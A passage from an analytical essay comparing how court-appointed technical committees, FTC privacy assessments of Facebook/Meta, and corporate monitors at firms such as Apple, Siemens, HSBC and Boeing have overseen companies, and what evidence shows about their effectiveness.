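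If engineers abandoned good ideas for this reason, the judgments had a chilling effect that would not appear in the committee's records. But Sinofsky gives no example of an abandoned feature, and he found the remedies easier to deal with than the litigation's side effects outside the office. Employees had to defend the company at family dinners, and he spent time on the phone reassuring the parents of students he wanted to hire. A lighter decree would not have prevented these effects, because they came from the verdict and the publicity. He also misremembers the decree. He writes that Microsoft voluntarily extended it by two years, but the company agreed to extend only the protocol clause and some related terms, and it opposed extending the rest.

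In 2019, Bill Gates told an audience in Washington that Microsoft had narrowly missed becoming the leading supplier of mobile phone software. "We were distracted during our antitrust trial," he said, and Microsoft had not put its best people on the work. The journalist Aaron Pressman disputes this in *Why Google Won't End Up Like Microsoft* (2019). He argues that Microsoft's phone software was clumsy and too much like Windows, and that Microsoft charged phone makers for it, while Google gave Android away and let them change it. He adds that mobile networks and chips were not ready for modern smartphones in the 1990s.

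Gates was also blaming the trial, which had ended before the supervision began. The decree did little to restrict Microsoft in phones, because its definition of a personal computer excluded handheld devices. Pressman's account resembles the explanation Langlois relies on for IBM's troubles. Microsoft treated phones as a way to extend its hold on the desktop, much as IBM's mainframe divisions had treated the PC. Distraction may have delayed Microsoft somewhat, but it does not explain why the company charged for software that its main rival gave away.

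There is better evidence that the judgments made Microsoft more accommodating. When Kollar-Kotelly extended them in 2008, Brad Smith, the company's general counsel, said "We built Windows Vista in compliance with these rules", according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Two More Years of Court Oversight*. The changes that the plaintiffs obtained in Vista support his claim, though a company's lawyer could be expected to make it. Microsoft had also claimed in 2002 to have accepted duties beyond those the court could have imposed, and it continued to accept extra duties. In 2008 it objected that the judgments did not require it to write overviews of how the protocols worked together, then agreed to write 19 of them. It also put its protocol documents on its website for free. The plaintiffs could still ask for three more years of supervision, so Microsoft may have thought that fighting each extra demand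 was not worthwhile.

Other software companies may have gained from the case as a whole. Two management scholars, Sruthi Thatchenkery and Riitta Katila, reported in 2023 that makers of business infrastructure software that depended on Microsoft's platform became more innovative but less profitable after the antitrust action. Greater competition could produce both results. Microsoft also paid billions of dollars to settle private lawsuits that followed the government's case, and those lawsuits may have restrained it as much as the judgments did. So the finding is evidence that antitrust action can help other firms innovate, but only weak evidence that a technical committee can.

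### A committee for Google

Judge Amit Mehta, of the same federal court in Washington, ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He set out the remedy in September 2025, and the final judgment followed in December (Sharma 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He limited the contracts that make Google the default search engine to one year, and he ordered the company to share parts of its search index and some data about users' behaviour with "qualified competitors" and to supply them with search results and advertisements.

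These duties resemble the protocol clause because Google has to hand over something complicated in a form that others can use. Mehta therefore ordered a technical committee to help the plaintiffs enforce them. As at Microsoft, each side nominated members. In January 2026 he appointed the first three, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd (MLex, *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies*, 2026). Savage, the chair, is a former Microsoft general manager, according to Drecksler's *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy* (2026). The three then had to recommend two more members.

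The Google committee has a wider role than Microsoft's did. It helps decide which rivals qualify for the data, so its advice can determine who benefits from the remedy. According to a court filing published by the U.S. Department of Justice in May 2026, this is partly why Google may challenge any committee recommendation about what the judgment means or requires, and have the judge hear its objection. Microsoft could negotiate over its committee's conclusions, but the plaintiffs could not put them before the court. Google is therefore better protected against mistaken recommendations, but it also has more opportunities to delay correct ones.

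Google's right to object led immediately to a dispute over secrecy. Rivals have to give the committee confidential information, and Google wanted to see enough of it to contest the results. Courthouse News reported that the Justice Department proposed to show Google and its lawyers only what appeared in the committee's final written recommendations. Google could make limited requests for more, subject to the department's approval. An executive of DuckDuckGo, a small search company, warned that Google might otherwise see its plans for future products. Google replied that it needed to take an active part. *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (May, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Mehta decided that Google deserved more information, but expected to settle future disputes quickly.

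PYMNTS reported that the government also wanted renewable three-year terms for committee members, while Google argued for one year. Members may not work for Google or a competitor for a year after they leave, half as long as in the Microsoft case. In August the parties were still discussing how Google would protect members and staff against legal claims, according to a status report published by the Justice Department. The court has since approved the remaining members.

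Demand for what Google must share looks stronger than demand for Microsoft's protocols ever was. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to running Google's committee, with contributions from staff of DuckDuckGo and of adMarketplace, an advertising company. The Knight-Georgetown Institute published it as a resource for the committee and the court. Rivals that help to design a supervisor will also have views about how generous it should be, as AT&T's competitors did when they commented on the Bell companies' waivers. But their involvement means that this committee, unlike Microsoft's, can test its work with companies that are waiting to use it.

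By late October 2026, Google was complaining that the federal and state governments were demanding measures beyond those in Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have appealed and asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December. The Microsoft committee did most of its useful work after the appeals court had settled which conduct was illegal, whereas Google's committee has to start while the appeals court could still change the remedy or overturn the ruling behind it.

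## Facebook's privacy orders and required internal reviews

Microsoft's technical committee read source code and tested the company's documents itself. The FTC instead ordered Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, to review its own products for privacy risks and to hire an assessor, an outside firm that periodically certifies a company's compliance program to a regulator. The FTC issued one such order in 2012 and a much stricter one after Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in 2019.

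### Seven years under the 2012 order

The 2012 order, which the FTC announced that August, settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook promised not to mislead users about privacy, to get their consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings, and to run a comprehensive privacy program. An independent professional would assess the program every two years for 20 years. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement* reports that J. Thomas Rosch, the only commissioner to vote against the order, questioned whether it was in the public interest.

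Facebook paid no fine for the violations in the FTC's complaint. The FTC (2012) told a member of the public who had asked for one that the law did not allow it, but that Facebook could face penalties if it broke the order. The order's standard was loose. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), Facebook's privacy program had to be "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks.

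In July 2019 the government accused Facebook of breaking the order. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc*, a summary of the complaint, gives two examples of the alleged deception. Facebook did not tell users that friends who could see their information could pass it on to app developers and advertisers. In 2014 it announced that apps would no longer get data about users' friends, but it kept supplying that data for at least another year. The government also alleged that the privacy program was inadequate.

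Facebook settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested them. But in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about its privacy practices, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. In that scandal, a political consultancy obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz app. The ruling followed a trial, so it is stronger evidence than a settlement would be that Facebook misled its users, which both FTC orders prohibited.

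In its assessment, the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned of the Cambridge Analytica leak in December 2015.

The law professor Chris Hoofnagle explained in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016) why an assessment is weaker than an audit. An auditor applies an outside standard, but in an assessment the client sets the standard and the assessor confirms that the client meets it. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the privacy lawyer Megan Gray criticized assessors for relying on companies' own statements about their controls. If Facebook's standard did not cover what app developers did with data about users' friends, an assessor could find that Facebook met the standard even if that data leaked.

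### What the FTC added in 2020

A judge approved the new settlement in April 2020. Joe Simons, then the FTC's chair, said it was meant to change Facebook's "entire privacy culture". MPR News' *FTC fines Facebook $5B, adds oversight for privacy mishaps* (2019) described the fine, about a month's sales, as unlikely to do much financial harm to a company with nearly $56 billion in revenue in 2018.

The detailed terms are in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which the agency issued over two commissioners' dissents. Some are specific bans that an inspector can check. Facebook may not use phone numbers that people gave it for account security to target advertisements, and it must scan its data stores for unprotected passwords. Most of the order, however, concerns who inside the company must know about privacy risks:

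- A committee of independent directors meets at least four times a year to review the privacy program.
- Compliance officers run the program, and only a majority of that committee can remove them.
- Mark Zuckerberg, as chief executive, certifies to the FTC every quarter that the program complies with the order, and every year that the company does.
- The assessor reports every two years and meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present.

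Firing a director for their work on the committee takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Zuckerberg held more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not do it alone.

The order also addressed the problems that Hoofnagle and Gray had raised. The assessor may not rely mainly on management's word and must explain why its evidence is sufficient. It has to judge whether each part of the program works and list any gaps. It must also give the FTC its documents on request, even if they contain trade secrets. Facebook still chooses the assessor, subject to approval by the committee and an FTC official, so the assessor still has an interest in keeping Facebook as a client. Researchers have studied this conflict of interest in other kinds of auditing.

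### One feature, from review to certificate

Suppose Instagram, which Facebook owns, plans a map that shows teenagers where their friends are. Before launch, Facebook must review the risks, the safeguards and the notice users will get. The order lets the company decide who submits the feature and who reviews it. The reviewers record a decision, and the order's examples are approval, approval if the team adds safeguards, and rejection.

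The map is a new product aimed at minors, so it counts as a material risk and needs a longer written statement. The statement must describe the data, how users consent and what could go wrong. It must also list any known safeguard that the team did not adopt, with the reason. If a reviewer suggested showing only the user's city and the team refused, the statement must include the reason for refusing, which gives later readers a specific decision to question. But the requirement covers only known safeguards, so a team that looks for fewer has less to explain.

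If the map launched on 15 January and the board committee met on 12 May, the timetable would look like this.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before 15 January | Facebook's reviewers assess the map and record their decision |
| 15 January | The map launches |
| By 21 April | The assessor receives the written statement and a list of all review decisions from the first quarter |
| By 28 April | The assessor receives a summary of the quarter's main risks |
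| By 12 May | Zuckerberg and the compliance officers certify the quarter to the FTC |
| 12 May | The committee discusses the program with the assessor |

So teenagers could use the map for three months before an outsider had to see the file. The FTC gets the quarterly report only if it asks. The agency, the assessor and the board committee have no vote on the launch. The order does not expressly forbid Facebook to launch a product its own reviewers have rejected, although doing so would be hard to reconcile with its duty to run a program that protects privacy.

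Signing also requires less of Zuckerberg than it appears to. A false certificate could expose him to civil or criminal penalties, but the order lets him rely solely on his own knowledge, certificates from his staff, and summaries of the reviews and data leaks. He can therefore sign truthfully without having read the statement about the map. The staff who sign those certificates may be more careful, since investigators would come to them if one proved false.

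The quarterly list of decisions is the most useful record because it would show how often reviewers attached conditions or refused approval, but it is not public. The order also requires descriptions only of the reviewed products that Facebook eventually launched. It therefore requires the least information about abandoned projects, which would provide most of the evidence that reviews were working.

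### More people and longer reviews

Zuckerberg announced in July 2019 that the compliance work would occupy hundreds of engineers and more than a thousand people in all, and that new products would take longer to build. He made this forecast on the day of the settlement, when Facebook had reason to present the terms as demanding. Nobody has published launch times from before and after the order that would show how much longer products took.

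In a legal filing, Meta (2024) described billions of dollars of investment, thousands of people working full time on privacy and millions of lines of code. By 2025 the company put its privacy spending since 2019 at more than $8 billion, little more than 1 percent of its revenue over the period. These figures show that Meta built a large privacy program, but they don't show whether the reviews changed any product.

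### When a gap becomes a violation

In June 2021 the new assessor, Protiviti, finished its first report, which covered the program's first six months. On 3 May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy program and proposed a tougher order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three* (2023) quotes the agency's claim that the gaps and weaknesses posed "substantial risks to the public", but the agency had blacked out most of the details, so readers could not see what the gaps were.

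The FTC also cited two coding errors. One let children on the chat app Messenger Kids talk to people their parents had not approved. The other let apps keep receiving information about people who had stopped using them. Meta replied that both errors predated the order.

In EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, a group of privacy advocates called the 2020 order ineffective and said the assessor had found widespread violations. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on the first of a series of reports when a newer one was due that summer. Meta said that the assessor had found the "key foundational elements necessary for an effective program" in place, that the company had since fixed every gap, and that the FTC had filed its case hours before FTC staff were due to hear the newer results.

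Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without the full reports, but they can judge some of the arguments. Meta contends that the order requires a program with certain listed parts and that it built all of them. That reading would make the program a checklist, but the order requires those parts "at a minimum", words Meta's summary omits, and separately requires the company to test every year whether its safeguards work. However, the order also provides for the assessor to find gaps and the company to repair them, so a gap cannot be a violation merely because it exists. Whether it is one depends on how serious it was and how long Meta left it open.

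Meta's point about incentives is stronger. It said many of the gaps were failures to meet rules it had set for itself beyond the order's requirements. For example, it had extended its privacy training to interns and contractors, although the order covered only employees. If missing a voluntary target can lead to an accusation, a company's lawyers will advise it to set lower targets. Staff may also tell the assessor less. The Microsoft decree avoided this problem by barring the government from using the technical committee's findings as evidence. But a company that is never penalized for its gaps has little reason to fix them quickly. Penalizing only the gaps still open after a deadline would have addressed both concerns.

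Meta also argued that the FTC had not identified any harm to users. That is weak evidence of safety, since people rarely learn which company leaked their data, and the order was meant to reduce risk before harm occurred. The FTC's count of gaps does not measure risk either, because twenty missing signatures could matter less than one unmonitored app developer. In public, the FTC cited the number of flaws and Meta cited its spending and staffing, while the evidence that could show whether Meta had become more cautious stayed in the confidential lists of decisions.

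### A proposal stuck in court

The FTC used its power to change its own orders rather than asking the court to punish Meta, although Judge Timothy Kelly had warned in 2020 that further violations would bring a harsher penalty. Its proposal would ban Meta from making money from data about people under 18. Meta counted more than 800 proposed changes.

One proposed change would stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The change would give Meta a strong reason to fix its program. But each launch would depend on the state of the whole program rather than on the product's own risks, so a fault in the monitoring of app developers could delay a harmless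 menu change for months. The Bell companies, by contrast, got a ruling on the specific business they wanted to enter.

Meta went to court to stop the proceeding, and the main steps so far have concerned who may decide:

- In November 2023 Kelly ruled that he had no power over the FTC's order, and Meta filed a separate suit that challenged the proceeding as unconstitutional.
- In January 2025 the FTC (2025) decided that it could reopen the settlement. Swift (2025), in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*, noted that the incoming chair, Andrew Ferguson, agreed, but that sanctions might still be years away.
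- In May 2025 the appeals court reversed Kelly in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025). It held that the detailed privacy terms were part of the court's own order, and sent the case back for Kelly to consider Meta's arguments.
- In April 2026 the government asked Kelly to reject Meta's new motion, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). It argued that Meta had settled knowing that the FTC could modify its own orders.

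The company's lawyer told Kelly in November 2026 that only the court has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The constitutional suit has been on hold since June 2025 (FTC, *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report*, 2026). The 2020 terms still apply three and a half years after the FTC's proposal.

*US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) reports that the proceeding could now end in a ban on using minors' data to train AI or target advertisements.

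The appeals court's ruling makes the privacy terms a consent decree in the full sense. In the FTC's *Facebook OTSC Hearing Oral Argument* (2024), Meta's lawyer argued that the proper remedies for a breach were contempt or civil penalties. To obtain either, the government would have to prove that Meta broke the order, which would test the 2020 terms more directly than an argument over whether to replace them.

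### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) presents a theory based on her studies of how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law forbade discrimination but did not specify how employers had to prevent it. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Judges then began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they had reduced discrimination, so employers had in effect helped define the standard by which courts judged them.

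Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Industry Unbound* (2021), drawing on interviews with people at technology companies. Waldman argued that privacy officers, training courses and impact assessments multiplied while engineers designed products much as before.

Facebook's first seven years under supervision fit Edelman's theory well. The order required a "reasonably designed" program, the company built one, and its assessor certified it while app developers kept their access to friends' data. The later history fits only in part. Meta still points to its structures as proof of compliance, as the theory predicts, but the FTC stopped accepting them as proof. The theory also doesn't imply that every privacy office is a sham, since an office that begins as a gesture can gain real influence if its staff have the information and the power to use it.

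The 2020 order gives privacy reviewers much more information than power. Its best feature is the requirement that Facebook explain why it rejects a safeguard. A product manager who must write down why a map feature needs exact locations, in a file that the assessor and perhaps the FTC will read, may decide that it doesn't need them. The compliance officers' protected status also helps, because a reviewer whose job depends on the product team will seldom refuse its requests.

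The order is weaker on timing, because it requires a review before launch but does not say how long before. A review in the last week, when the team has finished the code and booked the advertising, can add a consent screen but will rarely change the design. The plaintiffs in the Microsoft case began examining Windows Vista more than two years before its public release. An earlier review would have been little extra work for Facebook and would have let reviewers question the plan itself. AI labs also have to choose how early to review a model before releasing it.

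The other missing feature is a decision-maker outside the product's chain of command. A rule could have let the compliance officers hold back only products with material risks, and required Zuckerberg to sign any decision to overrule them. This would avoid the long queues that would form if the assessor could veto every launch. Each signature would refer to a particular risk, and the assessor could compare Zuckerberg's decisions to overrule the officers with what happened afterwards.

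### Automating the reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, which human reviewers had largely carried out until then. In most cases a product team would fill in a questionnaire and instantly get a decision, with a list of risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

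Meta said the change would make decisions faster and more consistent. It would automate only low-risk decisions, and human experts would still examine new or complicated issues. Former employees were worried, including Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, who said that most engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. Krieger had seen self-assessments sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization and told staff that automated checks were replacing much of the manual work.

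Whether automating reviews made products riskier depends on how often the human reviewers had required useful safeguards. For example, if they handled 900 low-risk changes a month, each of which waited a week, and required a useful safeguard in 1 percent of them, automation would save 900 weeks of waiting and lose up to nine safeguards. If the reviewers had only approved forms, automation would remove the delay without reducing safety. Meta could find out by having experienced reviewers check a random sample of automated approvals and counting how often they disagreed. The reviewers would also have to check the answers on the questionnaire, because software that relies on a team's own description will miss whatever the team leaves out.

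The 2020 order doesn't seem to rule out automation, since it requires a review but not a human reviewer. It requires the assessor to judge any safeguard that Meta changes partway through an assessment period, and to explain the evidence separately. Under the order's timetable, the first assessment to cover mainly the automated system runs from about April 2025 to April 2027, with a report due in summer 2027. Until then, the assessor can raise problems with the board committee every quarter, but the public will not see them.

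## Monitors placed in companies by prosecutors and judges

Prosecutors or a judge can require a company to take a monitor, usually because they doubt it will reform by itself. The monitor spends 18 months to three years questioning staff, reading documents and recommending changes. A monitor is harder for a company to keep out of its affairs than Meta's assessor, which Meta chose itself and which reported every two years. *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (Ford and Hess, 2009) traces the idea to the outsiders whom judges sent into prisons, schools and mob-controlled unions.

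Most corporate monitors today come from a deferred prosecution agreement, or from a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file no charges. These monitors answer to prosecutors. A judge can also appoint a monitor after a trial, and that monitor answers to the court. When a company pleads guilty, a judge must accept the deal, but prosecutors usually supervise the monitor.

### Choosing, paying and reporting

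As head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, Matthew Galeotti set out the current procedure for choosing monitors in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025). The company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they have had no ties to the company in the past two years, and the company promises not to hire the monitor for two years afterwards. Prosecutors interview the candidates, ask for new names if they are not satisfied, and recommend one to a committee of senior officials.

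Letting a company draw up the list of candidates for its monitor protects it against cronyism among prosecutors. In 2007 federal prosecutors in New Jersey picked John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, to monitor a medical device maker, and his firm stood to earn tens of millions of dollars. The Justice Department issued its first guidelines on monitors the next year. But a company that draws up the list can leave out anyone it fears.

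Prosecutors and companies both tend to want a former prosecutor as monitor. Ford and Hess (2011), in *Corporate Monitorships and New Governance Regulation*, found that prosecutors trust such people and that companies want a monitor whom prosecutors trust. Few of these former prosecutors had run a compliance program. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Hui Chen on Corporate Compliance and Remaking Corporate Monitorships* describes a monitor at a company that had paid one of the Justice Department's largest criminal penalties. The monitor was new to the work and struggled to understand its rules.

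A monitor's powers depend on the agreement. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, cite the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose 2005 agreement let the monitor order "any steps he believes are necessary". He reported to prosecutors every quarter, and managers saw the reports only after prosecutors had. The company dismissed its chief executive after the monitor uncovered an unrelated antitrust violation. Under other agreements, monitors could only advise, but a company that ignored the advice risked being found in breach.

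The monitorship ends when its term runs out, unless prosecutors extend it or stop it early. According to the Daily Journal's *The secret life of corporate monitors*, the Justice Department alone decides whether the company has kept its promises.

### Apple's fight with its monitor

One Department of Justice policy on monitors excludes those appointed by a judge and tells prosecutors to respect the court's own role and procedures in such cases.

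In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote of the federal court in Manhattan found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Her injunction restricted Apple's contracts with publishers and required a monitor to review the company's antitrust policies and training for two years. In October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department.

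Apple objected within weeks. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour, and his first two weeks cost $138,432. He wanted to interview senior executives and directors immediately, while Apple said the order gave it 90 days to revise its policies before he began. Bromwich complained that the company was blocking his interviews. Cote refused to suspend the monitorship in January 2014, and an appeals court agreed the next month. But the appeals court held, as the government had conceded, that Bromwich could examine only whether Apple had suitable policies and had explained them to staff, not whether employees were obeying antitrust law.

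This made the job manageable, but it confined the monitor to the parts of compliance that a company can most easily do for show. A training course is evidence that employees heard the rules, but weak evidence of what they will do in their next negotiation. In October 2015 the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship on schedule. It said that Apple now had meaningful antitrust policies and training, and gave this more weight than the difficulty of getting Apple to that point.

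There is no good evidence that Bromwich prevented another conspiracy. The limits on Apple's contracts directly restricted the conduct, and the publishers had signed consent decrees of their own. But the court handled the dispute between Apple and Bromwich well. Apple could take its complaints to someone other than the prosecutors who had sued it, the judges settled the monitor's powers within four months, and the public could read versions of his reports.

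### Siemens, the usual success story

In December 2008 the German engineering group Siemens pleaded guilty in Washington to breaking the accounting rules in America's foreign bribery law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, put the bribes at about $1.4 billion. Siemens paid about $1.6 billion in penalties in the United States and Germany and accepted a monitor for up to four years. The monitor, former German finance minister Theo Waigel, worked with an American law firm.

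Some evidence suggests that the Siemens monitorship succeeded. Siemens went from fewer than 100 compliance staff to several hundred, and Waigel certified at the end that the program was reasonably designed to prevent and detect bribery. But the growth in staff could be symbolic compliance, and the certificate rests on the judgment of one man whose reports stayed confidential. The Justice Department fought a news organization's request for them in court. Two later facts are stronger evidence. In 2013 Siemens told the Brazilian authorities about a cartel in railway contracts that dated back to the 1990s, and in the decade after Waigel left, American prosecutors did not charge the company with bribery again.

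But Siemens had begun to change before Waigel arrived. Its chairman and chief executive left in 2007, an outsider took over, and the company hired most of its new compliance staff before it pleaded guilty. A board willing to do that might have kept reforming without a monitor. In 2024, Siemens Energy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to using competitors' trade secrets in a 2019 bid for a power plant contract, when it still belonged to Siemens. The offence was not bribery, so Waigel's work may have improved the controls he examined without making the whole company more law-abiding.

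### HSBC and the sealed report

HSBC, a British bank, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012. It admitted that weak controls had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million, and it paid about $1.9 billion. Its monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor.

In April 2015 the Justice Department gave the court a summary of Cherkasky's latest report. He believed that HSBC was acting in good faith but progressing too slowly because of its culture and outdated technology. Some managers in its American investment bank had resisted criticism from the bank's own auditors. Early in 2016 HSBC told investors that he still had significant concerns about the pace. Cherkasky probably kept his independence, since he criticized a company that was paying his fees. Bank examiners had supervised HSBC throughout, so his criticism also suggests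 that a monitor can add something to ordinary regulation.

The public never saw the full report, which ran to about 1,000 pages. Hubert Moore, a customer in a mortgage dispute with the bank, asked the court to release it. In January 2016 Judge John Gleeson, who had insisted on supervising the agreement when he approved it, ordered the release of a redacted version. The government and HSBC appealed. The law professor Brandon Garrett (2016), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Professor Brandon L. Garrett in Support of Appellee*, took Moore's side, arguing that the monitorship raised issues of great public importance. In July 2017 the appeals court reversed Gleeson. It held that a judge has no general power to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see.

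There are some sound reasons to keep monitors' reports secret. A detailed account of a bank's weak controls would help money launderers, and Veronica Root (now Veronica Root Martinez), in *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, notes the argument that employees speak more frankly in confidence. She also gives the opposing argument that publication would act as a further check on a company's reforms. In 2023 she proposed publishing information about how monitorships turn out, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). This could provide that check while keeping the benefits of secrecy if it covered, say, how many recommendations the company had carried out and how late, but left out the details of each weakness.

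HSBC's five-year deferred prosecution agreement expired on schedule in December 2017, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Outsiders could not tell whether the bank had fixed its compliance problems or had only reached the end of the term.

### What monitors told researchers

In the summer of 2008 Ford and Hess interviewed 20 people about how monitors work. Nine had served as monitors for the Justice Department or the SEC, out of 32 such monitors the researchers approached. The others were mostly prosecutors, regulators and compliance consultants. No monitored company replied to the researchers. Monitors proud of their work were probably more willing to talk, which makes the problems they described more believable.

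The clearest finding is that the work depended heavily on who the monitor was. Under almost identical instructions, one monitor interviewed people at every level of a company and sat in on meetings, while another checked only procedures and controls because he did not think anyone could measure culture. The government's press release had blamed the second company's crimes on its corrupt culture. Some monitors saw no need to talk to anyone below senior management, although senior managers usually have the most favorable view of how staff behave.

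Inexperience could also lead a monitor to misread the evidence. One lawyer who later became a monitor took a seldom-used hotline for reporting misconduct as a sign of a healthy company. The compliance consultants disagreed, because employees who fear retaliation don't call either. A monitor who checks only that the hotline exists would approve it whether employees had no misconduct to report or were afraid to report it.

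There were few ways to correct monitors' mistakes. Some prosecutors discussed the reports closely with the monitor, while others gave almost no response. Many monitors felt ultimately answerable only to themselves and their reputations. They seldom consulted one another and could not read earlier reports, so each learned by trial and error at the company's expense.

The interviews also show how a monitor can change decisions. One compliance officer got proposals past reluctant managers by having the monitor put them in a report, which the board would find hard to reject. The officer already knew what was wrong and gained authority from the monitor's support. Such an ally would have helped the privacy reviewers at Facebook, who had information but could not stop a launch. The help ends when the monitor leaves, however, unless the officer has gained some lasting power by then.

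### Fewer violations, for a while

Gallo and colleagues tested whether monitors reduce lawbreaking. They studied 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that publicly listed companies signed from 2001 to 2019, using a registry that Garrett helped build. Fifty-nine of the agreements required a monitor. They counted each company's violations of all kinds, from accounting fraud to unsafe workplaces, and compared the change at monitored companies with the change at the others.

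While the agreements were in force, monitored companies committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than the comparison predicted. After the monitors left, the difference shrank enough that it could easily have been due to chance. This is the best available evidence that monitors make companies more cautious, but it suggests that the effect is temporary.

The effect is smaller than Gallo and colleagues suggest. They estimate 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they get this figure by applying their percentage reductions to 46 violations, the average company's total over the 20-year sample period. The average agreement lasts 30 months. Such a company would commit about six violations in that time, so a monitor would prevent one or slightly more.

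How prosecutors choose companies for monitoring complicates the comparison. They were more likely to require a monitor after severe offences, and less likely when a company had confessed voluntarily or had more independent directors. Monitors could look less effective than they are because they get harder cases, or more effective because companies at their worst have the most room to improve. Gallo and colleagues matched companies on these traits and found much the same effect, and the two groups' violations had followed similar paths beforehand. Matching agreements by their wording gave a slightly smaller and less certain estimate. The study did not measure managers' intentions.

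Some of the drop may also come from regulators inspecting monitored companies less often. If an environmental inspector skips a factory because the company already has a monitor, recorded violations fall even if behaviour hasn't changed. The study found no statistically significant fall in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency. Among companies that the agency inspects at all, the study's best estimate is a fall of roughly 23 percent during the monitorship, close to the fall in violations, but the margin of error includes no fall at all. The test therefore doesn't settle whether fewer inspections explain some of the drop in violations.

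The researchers think monitors work by changing a company's norms, which they measured by how executives answered questions on investor calls. Executives talked more about ethics and compliance while the monitor was there and stopped afterwards. Such talk is easy to produce, but changes in it coincided with changes in violations. The change lasted longer when the monitor had done the job before or stayed longer. With only 59 monitored agreements, the researchers could not show that experience or longer stays reduced violations.

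Monitors cost the average company about 2 percent of a year's profit. The study also reports a lasting drop in innovation. After the monitors left, the value of new patents at monitored companies fell by 56 percent relative to the others. A drop that size would be a large chilling effect, but the estimate deserves little weight by itself because it barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance and patents vary so much from year to year.

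Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) is harsher, concluding that such agreements do not prevent companies from breaking the law again. The consumer group cites large multinationals that avoided prosecution more than once. Its examples show that reform often fails, but a huge company will commit some violations under any regime. To judge the agreements, one would need to know how often similar companies reoffend after a conviction.

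### Boeing without a monitor

In January 2021 Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement over the 737 MAX, after two of the planes had crashed and killed 346 people. Two Boeing pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because they considered the misconduct neither widespread nor the work of senior managers, and Boeing reported on its own progress. When victims' families asked Judge Reed O'Connor to impose a monitor, he ruled in 2023 that he had no power to do so.

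On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing said it had honoured the terms.

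A monitor might well have raised the alarm sooner, since three years of self-reporting had not led prosecutors to declare a breach before the accident. But the breach concerned controls against fraud, while the missing bolts were a failure of factory work and record-keeping, so a lawyer reviewing anti-fraud training would have had little reason to visit the assembly line. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Root Martinez criticizes the habit of choosing lawyers as monitors even where the failure lay in engineering, and recommends mixed teams.

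Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December because it gave the court little role in choosing and supervising the monitor and included a clause about diversity in the selection. In May 2025 the Justice Department replaced the plea deal with a non-prosecution agreement, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and hire its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November, although he thought the agreement did too little to hold Boeing to account.

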